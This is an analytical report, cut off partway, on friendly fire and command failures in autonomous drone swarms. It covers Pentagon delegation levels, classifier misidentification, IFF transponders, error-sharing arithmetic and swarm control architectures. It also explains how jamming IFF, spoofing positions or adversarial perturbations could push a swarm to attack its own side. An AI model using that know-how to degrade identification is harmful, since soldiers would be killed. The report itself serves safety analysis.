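# Friendly Fire and Unreliable Command in Autonomous Drone Swarms

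## What is delegated to a drone swarm, and what counts as friendly fire

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and adjust to each other's actions in flight. Armed forces want swarms because one operator can direct many aircraft, and because drones that coordinate among themselves depend less on the radio link to that operator, which an enemy will try to jam (drown out with noise). But software then makes choices that soldiers used to make during a mission, such as which target to attack, when, and with which drone. A delegated tactical decision is a choice of this kind that no person approves.

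A state that delegates decisions to a drone swarm risks having the swarm attack its own troops or fail to follow an order, including an order to stop. How likely these failures are depends a good deal on which decisions the software makes. So does whether the state should field such swarms before its rivals accept limits or its allies are ready.

### One mission, decision by decision

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical mission in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. A person or a program must then decide where to search, what each detected object is, which drone attacks which tank, when each attack starts, whether it goes ahead, and when to call off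 the mission.

The US Defense Department sorts weapons into three levels by how many of these decisions a person keeps. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. This corresponds roughly to a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. (Only roughly, because an operator who selects a group approves several attacks at once.) An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which puts the human on the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, needs no further intervention. Applied to the tank mission, the levels look like this:

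| Decision | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person sets the area; software may divide it up | Same | Same |
| Identify | Software may suggest; person confirms | Software, with a person watching | Software |
| Assign | Person or software, among targets a person chose | Software | Software |
| Time | Person or software, after approval | Software | Software |
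| Attack | Person approves | Software, unless a person vetoes | Software |
| Stop | Person withholds approval; after release, needs a working link | Person overrides, over a working link | Preset limits on time and area, or a recall if a link exists |

Searching is the least contentious task to delegate. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a three-week trial on Salisbury Plain in England, where Australian, British and American soldiers assigned an area of interest to up to six drones. Software divided the wooded sector, ran the scan and sent images back to the operator's device. If it had divided the sector badly, the search would have taken longer, with little other harm.

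A broken radio link matters most in the attack row. With a human in the loop, drones that hear nothing from the operator do not attack, whereas with a human on the loop they go ahead. An enemy who jams the link in the second case therefore removes the operator's veto without stopping the attack. Designers can prevent this by programming the drones to break off when they lose contact, a response engineers call lost-link behaviour, but an enemy with a jammer can then defeat a swarm that always breaks off.

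The scattered tanks also expose a gap inside the semi-autonomous level. The commander approved an attack on a particular formation, which no longer exists. Just Security finds the Pentagon's definition unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the same area, and suggests that such a hunt would break the chain of human judgement behind the original approval. If a friendly armoured vehicle is also there when the drones arrive, software has to decide whether it is a target, a decision nobody had to make when the commander gave approval. The weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous.

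The label on a weapon is weak evidence of who decides what. The American arms maker Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Policy keeps the drone at the lower level of delegation, though the hardware could do more. American policy does not rule out the higher level either. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has complained that people keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The Pentagon's actual rule, which Horowitz (2025) sets out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard with no agreed definition.

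A UN group of governmental experts recently agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that is close to the American one, but Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider both too broad. The American definition also covers landmines and missile interceptors. They also object to the word "can", which matters for swarms that malfunction. On a strict reading, a weapon that "can" select and engage targets is in working order, so a regulation using that word would not cover one that had malfunctioned. Their own definition adds "if properly functioning".

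### Swarms, masses and homing drones

Drones that fly separately are not a swarm, however many there are. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* recounts that more than 100 Iranian drones flew some 1,700 kilometres to Israel in June 2025. They included the Shahed-136, a cheap drone that in its basic form flies to coordinates loaded before launch. If air defences shoot one down, the next keeps to its own route. Drones flown this way can hit their own side, but mainly in the way a missile can, because somebody entered the wrong coordinates or the navigation failed.

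Software that homes in on a target does not make a swarm either. At an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, an operator using Auterion software spotted four vehicles and marked them with a function named Pixel Lock. The drones then went after their targets on their own, according to Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*. Auterion describes the 20 drones it flew there as a swarm, and they may well have coordinated their flight, but a person chose the targets. If one of the four vehicles had been friendly, the drones would have attacked it because of the operator's error. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, by the company's own account, one operator commanded three armed drones that destroyed three separate targets. Auterion (2026) presented this as a global first, but it does not show that software picked the targets.

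The word "swarm" has long implied more coordination than drones could manage. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes experiments at MIT in 2006 in which a ground computer fed data to a few drones that cooperated only partly, and each run took weeks to plan. Some current systems do coordinate attacks. In Ukrainian units, a person still identifies the target, but software then determines which drone in a small group strikes first and when, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

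A drone can also choose its own target without being part of a swarm. Amir (2026) reported in September, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, that a Swedish drone had done this and struck the target, relying on a map that a person had drawn. Coordination and target choice are therefore separate abilities, and the hard case is a group of drones that has both.

### What armed forces are building

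The Pentagon is trying to buy that combination. Its Swarm Forge programme, the subject of DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), seeks groups of at least four drones that can complete a mission from finding a target to destroying it and can assign roles among themselves. Officials want software from several vendors to work together in one swarm. They wrote that the swarm should need "minimal operator intervention" and remain under "meaningful human command", which could mean that a person steers little but approves every attack, or that a person mostly watches.

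The same officials want to be able to adjust "confidence thresholds" during a mission, meaning the level of confidence required before the software labels an object as a given type. They called this in-field learning, but it is unclear whether a person or the software would make the adjustment. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that learns in real time and can alter its own program almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required to field it lawfully. An operator who adjusts a threshold within tested limits does not raise this problem.

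The Pentagon has selected 25 companies for the second test event of its Swarm Forge initiative (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*), and it wants packages of drones, software and tactics ready for operational units in 90 days or less. Separately, Shield AI is to put its software on LUCAS, an American attack drone, so that one operator can command a group of them. The company promises that the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*). That is hard to reconcile with an operator being in command, unless the operator's role ends early. In November 2026 the US Army staged coordinated drone strikes with live munitions in Germany, alongside uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests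 drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*).

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American effort under one headquarters. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's 12th combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

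*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the command's approved mission from a memo dated 30 November. The command is to integrate the armed forces and industry so as to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy lose more money than the command spends. The memo set 4 December 2026 as the date for guidance to the forces and for instructions to the services on careers in robotics. Consultation with Congress about the command's powers is due by 31 December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement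 does not mention the risk to friendly troops, which is unsurprising in so short a text. The timetable is more telling, because it leaves ten months to write doctrine for massed robotic forces, and the Swarm Forge officials conceded in their solicitation that the United States has none.

### Friendly fire, identification and obedience

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The attacker may take a friendly unit for an enemy, or aim at a real enemy and hit friendly forces instead. The term does not cover weapons that go off by accident or harm to civilians.

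On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon dropped the term "friendly fire", two days after American forces shot down one of their own F-16 fighters near the Strait of Hormuz. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that it would instead write "incorrect targeting" for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). He said that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire and that troops deserve accurate terms (Frank, *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*). The new label is arguably less accurate, because in ordinary English it also covers a strike on a school. It also doesn't fit some swarm failures, since a swarm may hit its own side because an order to stop never arrived, even though the original targeting was sound.

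Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. Soldiers and software can draw on the object's appearance, position and behaviour, and on reports of where friendly units are. They can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one unit sends a coded radio query and a friendly unit's equipment returns a coded answer. A valid answer proves that the unit is friendly, but a unit that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with broken or missing IFF equipment.

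When a swarm gets no radio answer, it has to rely heavily on its cameras. At Salisbury Plain the three armies shared training images to teach their AI models to tell friendly from enemy forces. A drone pilot quoted in the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) called loading the images "a mammoth task". The armies also had to agree in advance on what a swarm may and may not do, a separate problem that better cameras will not solve.

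Command reliability is the probability that a swarm receives an order, interprets it as the commander intended and acts on it in time. It is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

$$C = P(\text{received}) \times P(\text{interpreted correctly}) \times P(\text{acted on in time})$$

If each were 95 percent, for illustration, C would be about 86 percent, and one order in seven would fail, including orders to stop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot keep an attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or consult its operator. Command reliability instead concerns how often a real swarm would do what its commander wants.

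In the tank mission, the swarm might strike the friendly armoured vehicle and kill its crew, which is the most serious kind of friendly fire. It might instead destroy its own drones, for instance if two dive at the same tank and the first explosion wrecks the second. No friendly soldier dies, and an army that treats drones as ammunition may tolerate many such losses. Or the swarm might fail to attack or stop when ordered. If it misses a recall and destroys enemy tanks an hour into a ceasefire, it could restart the war even though it harmed no friendly soldier.

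Evidence about one of these outcomes is a poor guide to the others. For example, a high count of drones lost to their own side's jammers is little help in estimating how often software would mistake a friendly crew for an enemy one. Reducing the risk of one outcome can also increase the risk of another. If designers make the software break off whenever it is unsure, they protect the friendly vehicle but make the swarm more likely to let the enemy tanks go when the brigade is counting on it.

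It is not known whether a swarm with delegated targeting has killed soldiers of its own side. None of the accounts of swarms cited above describes such a case, but they mostly concern tests and purchases, and none is based on a search for such cases. The earlier incidents that Toropin lists involve crewed American jets shot down by a warship or by Kuwaiti air defences. American forces may have had few opportunities for such an incident. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not explicitly denied doing so. The evidence is less clear for other countries. Russia has used a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, and the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 disputes the suggestion that its drone did so in Libya.

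Armies also have reasons to keep such accidents quiet, so an absence of known cases would be weak evidence that swarms are safe. Any estimate of the danger therefore has to rely on simulations, experiments on operators and the record of older weapons.

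## How a swarm can mistake its own side for the enemy

The friendly armoured vehicle in the tank mission survives only if the swarm's software does not declare it hostile. Before that decision, a sensor detects the vehicle, a classifier (a program that sorts images into types) labels it, and a radio sends it a request for identification. The software also checks the reported positions of friendly units, then combines the results into one estimate and compares it with a threshold. A mistake at any step can lead to an attack, and some mistakes affect every drone in the swarm at once.

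### One detection, step by step

A drone's camera may pick up a vehicle at dusk, when it is so far away that its image is only a few dozen pixels. Poor light, rain and trees hide the details that distinguish one vehicle from another, and the drone has little time for a second look. Butterworth-Hayes lists a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can identify a target from up to 1,500 metres by day and flies at more than 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would reach a stationary target in under half a minute. A swarm that hunts other drones has even less time. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards, notes that the fastest consumer drones of early 2021 could cover 500 metres in under 13 seconds, and that small drones fly low and reflect little radar energy.

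The classifier returns a label, such as a type of tank, with a confidence score. If both armies drive T-72 tanks, or one has captured some from the other, the classifier can label the type correctly without distinguishing friend from foe. Paint, markings and uniforms help until someone changes them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives changed uniforms as an example of how training data can go out of date during a long war, but offers no measurements. People also struggle with lookalikes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Is That Our "DOT"?* reports that the US Navy had trouble telling its own Puma drones from Iranian Ababils over the Gulf, and that homemade Islamic State drones looked just like the coalition's Ravens until it was too late to engage them.

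The next step is the IFF query. A friendly vehicle's reply may not get through even if its transponder (the device that answers) is undamaged. The transponder may have the wrong codes, the crew may have switched it off to avoid detection, or the enemy may be jamming the reply. In 2003, a faulty IFF system contributed to an American Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado jet and killing its crew.

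The software can also check the vehicle's location against reported friendly positions, but these go out of date quickly. After a minute, a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour is about 670 metres from its last reported position. If a spoofed satellite signal shifts the drone's estimate of its own position by 500 metres, the drone will also misplace everything it sees by about the same distance. The friendly vehicle then no longer matches any friendly marker on the map, even if its crew reported its position correctly a second earlier.

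A drone may combine clues such as camera images and replies to its IFF (identification friend or foe) signals, a process engineers call fusion. Suppose the camera alone leaves even odds that a vehicle is hostile, and that enemy vehicles never give a valid IFF reply. If 5 percent of friendly vehicles normally fail to answer, silence is 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. Silence raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent that the vehicle is hostile. But suppose the enemy jams the radio so that no friendly vehicle can answer. Silence is then equally likely from either side, so the probability should stay at 50 percent, but software that has not detected the jamming will still calculate 95 percent.

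If the threshold for an attack is 90 percent, this drone attacks its own side because the assumption about how often friendly units stay silent was wrong. The camera, the radio and the arithmetic all worked as designed.

### Recognition when conditions change

Classifiers do well on images that resemble their training set and can do very badly on others. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much their accuracy depends on the vehicle itself, using images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather. On a standard collection showing ten types of military vehicle, a modern neural network labelled 99.1 percent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still got 73.3 percent right, where guessing would have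 given 10 percent. The ground differed between vehicle types in some way that the network could use to identify them without seeing the vehicle.

This shortcut becomes a problem when the landscape changes. With a second collection, of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya trained the network on two simple landscapes and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on the familiar landscapes to 22.8 percent on the new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy on the new landscapes to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Most of the loss remained, so cropping out the background solves only a small part of the problem.

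A swarm's software could easily learn to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones by the scenery behind them. This could happen if an army records its own vehicles at home, on a training area such as Salisbury Plain, but gets its images of enemy vehicles from the front line. A friendly vehicle that moves up to the front line then appears against scenery that the training images showed only behind enemy vehicles, so the software may classify it as an enemy.

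Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. With the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya found average accuracy of 57 percent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training images, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. In another test, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while the other ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network labelled 9 percent of the images of those ten types correctly and assigned 89.5 percent to one of the 30 types it had seen from the test angle. It had labelled 22.4 percent correctly when none of the 40 types had images at that angle, so adding images of the 30 types made the other ten harder to recognise.

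This may be the most worrying of these results for friendly fire. An army is likely to collect many overhead images of enemy tanks and may have few of an ally's vehicles. If the same pattern holds, the software will tend to label an ally's vehicle as an enemy type instead of "unknown".

These results may not apply directly to small attack drones, because the tests of scene and angle used civilian vehicles, and such drones mostly carry cameras, not this kind of radar. Low accuracy also does not necessarily mean a high false-hostile rate, because software can mistake one friendly truck for another without labeling either as hostile.

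Cameras have been tested too, on an easier task. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software, trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of unseen military footage from France and Norway. The software only had to find people and vehicles, and both tanks and buses counted as vehicles. The best model scored 29.3 on average precision, a 0-to-100 measure that is higher when software finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air, which is roughly the view from an approaching drone.

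Part of that failure comes from the scoring. Some models found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel, which lowered their scores but would hardly matter in combat. Extra training on civilian drone footage from China raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but cut its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train on military images. Armies that have such images should do better, though the study does not show by how much. Its scores are a warning mainly for armies that field swarms before collecting those images, which is a risk with a deadline as short as the Pentagon's 90 days.

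### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also deliberately make identification harder. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations among the disturbances that radar recognition has to withstand. These perturbations are small changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to return the wrong label. *Identification ami-ennemi*, by the French cybersecurity group Campus Cyber, raises the simpler possibility of an enemy modifying its drones to copy the look or radio signals of friendly ones.

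Disguise of this kind mostly helps the enemy pass as a friend. To cause friendly fire, the enemy has to make friendly vehicles look hostile, which is harder because it cannot repaint them. It can still do so indirectly by jamming IFF replies, spoofing positions, or flying disguised drones until the defenders stop trusting anything that looks friendly. None of the research cited here measures how often such tricks would work against an armed swarm.

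### What share of attacks falls on friends

Even a low error rate can produce many attacks on friends if friends are numerous. Suppose a swarm attacks everything that it declares hostile, and that every object it detects is either friendly or hostile. Let *f* be the friendly share of detected objects. Let *a* be the false-hostile rate, the probability that the software declares a detected friendly unit hostile, and let *h* be the probability that it correctly declares an enemy hostile. The share of attacks that fall on friends is then

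$$S = \frac{f \cdot a}{f \cdot a + (1-f) \cdot h}$$

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 detected objects with *h* at 0.9. The inputs are illustrative because no armed force has published such rates for a swarm.

| Situation | *f* | *a* | Friends attacked | Enemies attacked | Share on friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in enemy territory | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | 855 | about 0.1% |
| Mixed forces, IFF working | 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 | 450 | about 2% |
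| Mixed forces, IFF lost | 0.5 | 0.3 | 150 | 450 | 25% |

The software is equally accurate in the first two rows, yet the share on friends rises nearly twentyfold because there are more friends to hit. Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

$$\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{a}{h}$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of friends to enemies in front of the swarm, and the second describes the software. A good record against targets far behind enemy lines is therefore weak evidence of how the same swarm would perform in close combat. Commanders can lower the first factor without changing the software, for instance by drawing boundaries that keep the swarm away from friendly units.

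In the third row, the second factor changes too. Losing IFF raises the false-hostile rate fifteenfold in this example, and one attack in four hits a friend. Jamming tends to be heaviest where the two armies meet, so both factors may well be at their worst in the same place.

The formula leaves out civilians and other neutral objects, some of which a real swarm would also attack. It gives only an average, so it does not show whether the mistakes happen one at a time or all together.

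### Shared error

A shared error is a mistake that many drones make at once because they run the same software or rely on the same data. Imagine 100 drones, each of which examines a friendly vehicle and has a 2 percent chance of declaring it hostile. If the errors are independent, the number of drones that go wrong, *X*, follows the binomial distribution, and the probability that ten or more do so is

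$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{100-k} \approx 0.00003$$

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 2 percent chance of mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy. If their errors are independent, ten or more drones will be wrong at once about 3 times in 100,000. If the error is fully shared, all 100 will be wrong together 2 times in 100. The average is two wrong drones in both cases, so a test that reports only the average error rate cannot show whether the errors are shared. The difference matters because an army could absorb two mistaken attacks, but a hundred at once might destroy a battalion's vehicles.

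Real swarms will fall between these extremes. Drones with the same software still see different vehicles from different angles, which makes some of their errors independent. But a false satellite signal or an out-of-date list of friendly positions misleads every drone that depends on it.

Buying software from several companies, as the Pentagon intends for Swarm Forge, should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Shaya repeated the tests with a second network of a different design, which had first been trained on about 180,000 radar images rather than on ordinary photographs, as the first had been. With the military vehicles blanked out, the second network still scored 79.2 percent, so it relied on the background even more than the first. Shaya did not check whether the two networks mislabelled the same images, but both had learned from the same training data to rely on the background. The software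 that Liezenga and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. Nearly all of it had been trained on one public collection of everyday photographs, and all of it did badly on small objects seen from the air.

With shared software, a single update can correct the fault in every drone before the next mission. But during the current mission, if the swarm times its attacks to land together, nobody has a chance to notice the first mistake and stop the rest.

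### Transponders and beacons

The most direct remedy is to have friendly units identify themselves by radio, and the equipment has shrunk a great deal. Around 2018 the US defence information centre DSIAC surveyed 22 small transponders in its *Small/Micro Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponder Survey*. Eleven could use Mode 5, the encrypted standard of the United States and NATO, and these weighed 1 to 7 pounds (0.5 to 3.2 kilograms) with their encryption units. Inside Unmanned Systems describes a later Mode 5 model that weighs 190 grams, and Shephard Media's *DoD approves miniature IFF transponder* describes one that weighs 53 grams and draws 3.5 watts. The newer weights may exclude the encryption unit, so the comparison is rough. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that the Russian state arms company Rostec puts the weight of its own identification device at under 90 grams.

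A transponder's price is harder to establish. Navy STP (2026), a US Navy programme that helps small firms bring technology into service, describes a miniature Mode 5 system for which the Navy ordered 1,200 encryption units in 2024. The follow-on contracts came to $48.6 million, but that money also paid for development and testing, so these figures do not give a unit price. One interceptor on Butterworth-Hayes's list costs $1,500 to $3,000. Armies buy such drones because they are cheap to lose, and a transponder that cost $1,500 would add at least half to the price of that one.

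A transponder on a drone answers queries from its own side's air defences, which helps protect the drone from them. Inside Unmanned Systems warns that a returning swarm without transponders would confuse friendly air defenders as much as it was meant to confuse the enemy's. But the drone's transponder does not protect the friendly armoured vehicle below from the drone. To spare the vehicle, the drones must be able to query it and it must be able to answer, as must every friendly truck and foot soldier the swarm might meet.

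In *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, Lassfolk and Kari propose a scheme that could in principle cover all of these, including devices that soldiers carry. Before a mission, each coalition member loads its devices with a digital certificate and a list of the authorities it trusts. Every radio message then carries the sender's certificate, the time and a digital signature. A device that overhears a message checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the message is recent and that the signature matches. The device does not have to transmit anything, so a drone can recognise friends without revealing its position.

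Lassfolk and Kari cite earlier work in which such checks added 13 to 27 percent more data to messages of 500 to 1,000 bytes. They suggest reducing this overhead by sending a short name for each authority. The scheme is a design that has not been tested in the field. It also identifies only units that transmit, so it cannot identify a tank crew that keeps its radio silent to hide from enemy direction finders.

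Every system in which friendly units announce themselves also gives away their positions. Sending a weak, narrow beam can reduce this risk because few others can pick it up. NextGenDefense reports that the Israeli company InTACT is adopting 60-gigahertz chips for this purpose. But the beam has to point at the right unit, which is harder when a hundred drones and their targets are all moving.

Civil drones already broadcast their identity under rules known as Remote ID, but a military swarm could not safely rely on these signals. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *TBRD*, point out that current standards do not specify how to authenticate the broadcasts, so they can be forged or replayed. Their fix adds half as much data as digital signatures would and cuts computing time a hundredfold. It builds on a method in which the sender reveals the key to each message a little later, so the receiver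 must wait to check the message. This delay is acceptable for air traffic control but a problem for a drone a few seconds from impact. Armies could also recognise a drone by small quirks in its radio signal, which are hard to fake. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) notes that this method also fails when the drone is not transmitting.

Capture threatens all of these systems. In the Second World War the Allies fitted explosives to their transponders so that crews could destroy them before a crash. Inside Unmanned Systems recounts that the Germans still recovered enough equipment to crack the code, and used it to track Allied aircraft. A swarm scatters far more hardware over enemy territory than a bomber fleet did. *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) describes a defence that generates each drone's secret key from tiny manufacturing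 differences in its chips, so that a captor finds no stored key to copy. The captor may still be able to switch on the whole drone and have it authenticate itself.

A coalition can blacklist captured devices, but Lassfolk and Kari leave open who would have the authority to add to the list and how updates would reach drones during a mission. Certificates that expire quickly would limit the damage from capture, but friendly units would become unknown if a battle outlasted their certificates and jamming blocked renewal.

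Each ally may also build a system that the others cannot read. Campus Cyber says that countries develop their own IFF for drones partly to keep control of the technology, and that no universal standard exists. Ukraine has moved towards a common standard within its own forces, with more than 15 manufacturers having integrated its UA DroneID system, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. The developers still planned to improve the protection of captured modules.

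### Cross-checks and stricter thresholds

Drones in a swarm can also check one another's identifications. Suppose three drones examine each object and the swarm attacks only if at least two declare it hostile. If their errors are independent, the chance of declaring a non-hostile object hostile falls from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent, and the chance of correctly declaring an enemy hostile rises from 90 to about 97 percent. Few safety measures improve both rates. The checks take extra flying time and require radio traffic that an enemy can jam or trace.

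If the error is fully shared, voting doesn't help, because all three drones make the same mistake. Even if only one error in ten is common to the whole swarm, voting cannot bring the error rate below 0.2 percent. Voting therefore helps most when the drones differ, for instance when one carries a thermal camera and another looks from a different angle. Fusion software must also track the source of each report, because if one drone repeats a label it received from another, the swarm may count one mistake as two independent sightings.

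A stricter threshold needs no new equipment, but it lets more enemies through. In the third row of the table, IFF is lost and the swarm hits 150 friends and 450 enemies. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-hostile rate from 0.3 to 0.1, and the rate at which the software recognises enemies from 0.9 to 0.6. The swarm then hits 50 friends and 300 enemies. This spares 100 friendly units and lets 150 more enemies escape, but the share of attacks on friends falls only from 25 to about 14 percent. To bring that share back to about 2 percent while still hitting 300 enemies, the false-hostile rate would have to drop to about 1.3 percent, lower than it was when IFF worked.

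The threshold is also only as reliable as the confidence score it uses. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses methods that estimate a radar detector's accuracy from its outputs, without comparing them with correct answers. These methods tend to overestimate accuracy when conditions differ from those in training. An operator who adjusts a swarm's threshold during a mission, as the Swarm Forge officials want to allow, may have little besides such estimates to rely on. Many objects could then pass a 90 percent threshold even though the software identifies them correctly far less than 90 percent of the time.

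Shaya suggests a check that does not depend on the score. The software has the drone's viewing angle, so it can calculate how far that angle is from the angle of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to a human analyst when the gap is large. This takes little computation and seems sensible, but it assumes that the drone still has a working link to an analyst.

Commanders will not always prefer the cautious setting. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited preliminary reports suggesting that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone. After such an attack, a commander has a strong reason to lower the threshold, even though friendly drones still return through the same airspace.

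## How orders and coordination fail inside a swarm

A swarm that identifies every vehicle correctly can still kill soldiers on its own side. In the tank mission, the brigade may call off the attack because friendly infantry is about to close in on the tanks and any further strike could hit them as well. Some drones may never receive the order, and others may carry it out in a way nobody intended.

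### Central, leader-based and distributed control

Under central control, one computer, usually on the ground, collects reports from all the drones and sends each one its task. The operator can see the whole mission and stop it from one place. But a drone that loses its link to the computer gets no further orders, and if an enemy jams or destroys the ground station, the whole swarm loses its link at once.

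Leader-based control moves the computer onto one of the drones. The operator then has to reach only the leader, which passes orders to the others over short links that are harder to jam. If the leader crashes, the others must choose a successor, and until they do, they receive no orders. The problem is worse if the leader is still flying but out of range of half the group. The cut-off half cannot tell this from a crash, so it may appoint its own leader, and a recall sent to the original leader then stops only half the attack.

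Under distributed control, no drone is in charge. Each runs the same program, exchanges messages with whichever drones are in range and picks its own task. The swarm can lose any one drone and carry on, which is much of the attraction for armies. But a recall has to reach every drone, and no drone holds a complete picture that an operator could inspect. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes a move in American military thinking towards less centralised and less direct command of swarms. An operator who gives general orders needs less radio traffic, but is less able to correct one drone that is about to make a mistake.

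Real designs can mix these types. For example, a person might approve a list of targets centrally and let the drones divide it among themselves. The approval and the division would then depend on different sets of links.

### Why no exchange of messages makes agreement certain

Suppose two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave this problem its best-known form in 1978.

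General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, but A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough. Assume that some procedure works once a certain number of messages have arrived. The general who sent the last of them attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. The procedure therefore works without the last message. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the generals attack together without having communicated. That is impossible, because B would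 not know of the plan. *Common knowledge revisited* states their result more starkly, saying that neither general ever attacks under any procedure that never lets one attack alone.

The result applies to a swarm whenever two sides must both act or both refrain. Suppose the brigade wants its infantry to advance only if the swarm stops, and the swarm to stop only if the infantry will advance, because otherwise the tanks get away. If the link between them might fail, no exchange of messages can guarantee that the two sides will act together or not at all.

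The brigade can avoid the problem by ordering the swarm to stop unconditionally and holding the infantry back until every drone has acknowledged. The drones do not need to know whether their acknowledgements arrived. If one is lost, the infantry waits and some tanks may escape, but nobody walks into an attack. Fixing a timetable before launch also removes the need for messages, unless someone wants to change it.

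### Agreement by averaging

Drones must also agree on quantities, such as the time of an attack or the centre of a scattered formation. A standard method, which Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) review in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, has each drone continually move its estimate towards those of its neighbours:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j \in N_i} (x_j - x_i)$$

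Here $x_i$ is drone *i*'s estimate, and $N_i$ is the set of drones whose messages it can receive. If two-way links connect the whole swarm, directly or through other drones, all the estimates converge on the average of the starting values. If the network splits, each part converges on its own average.

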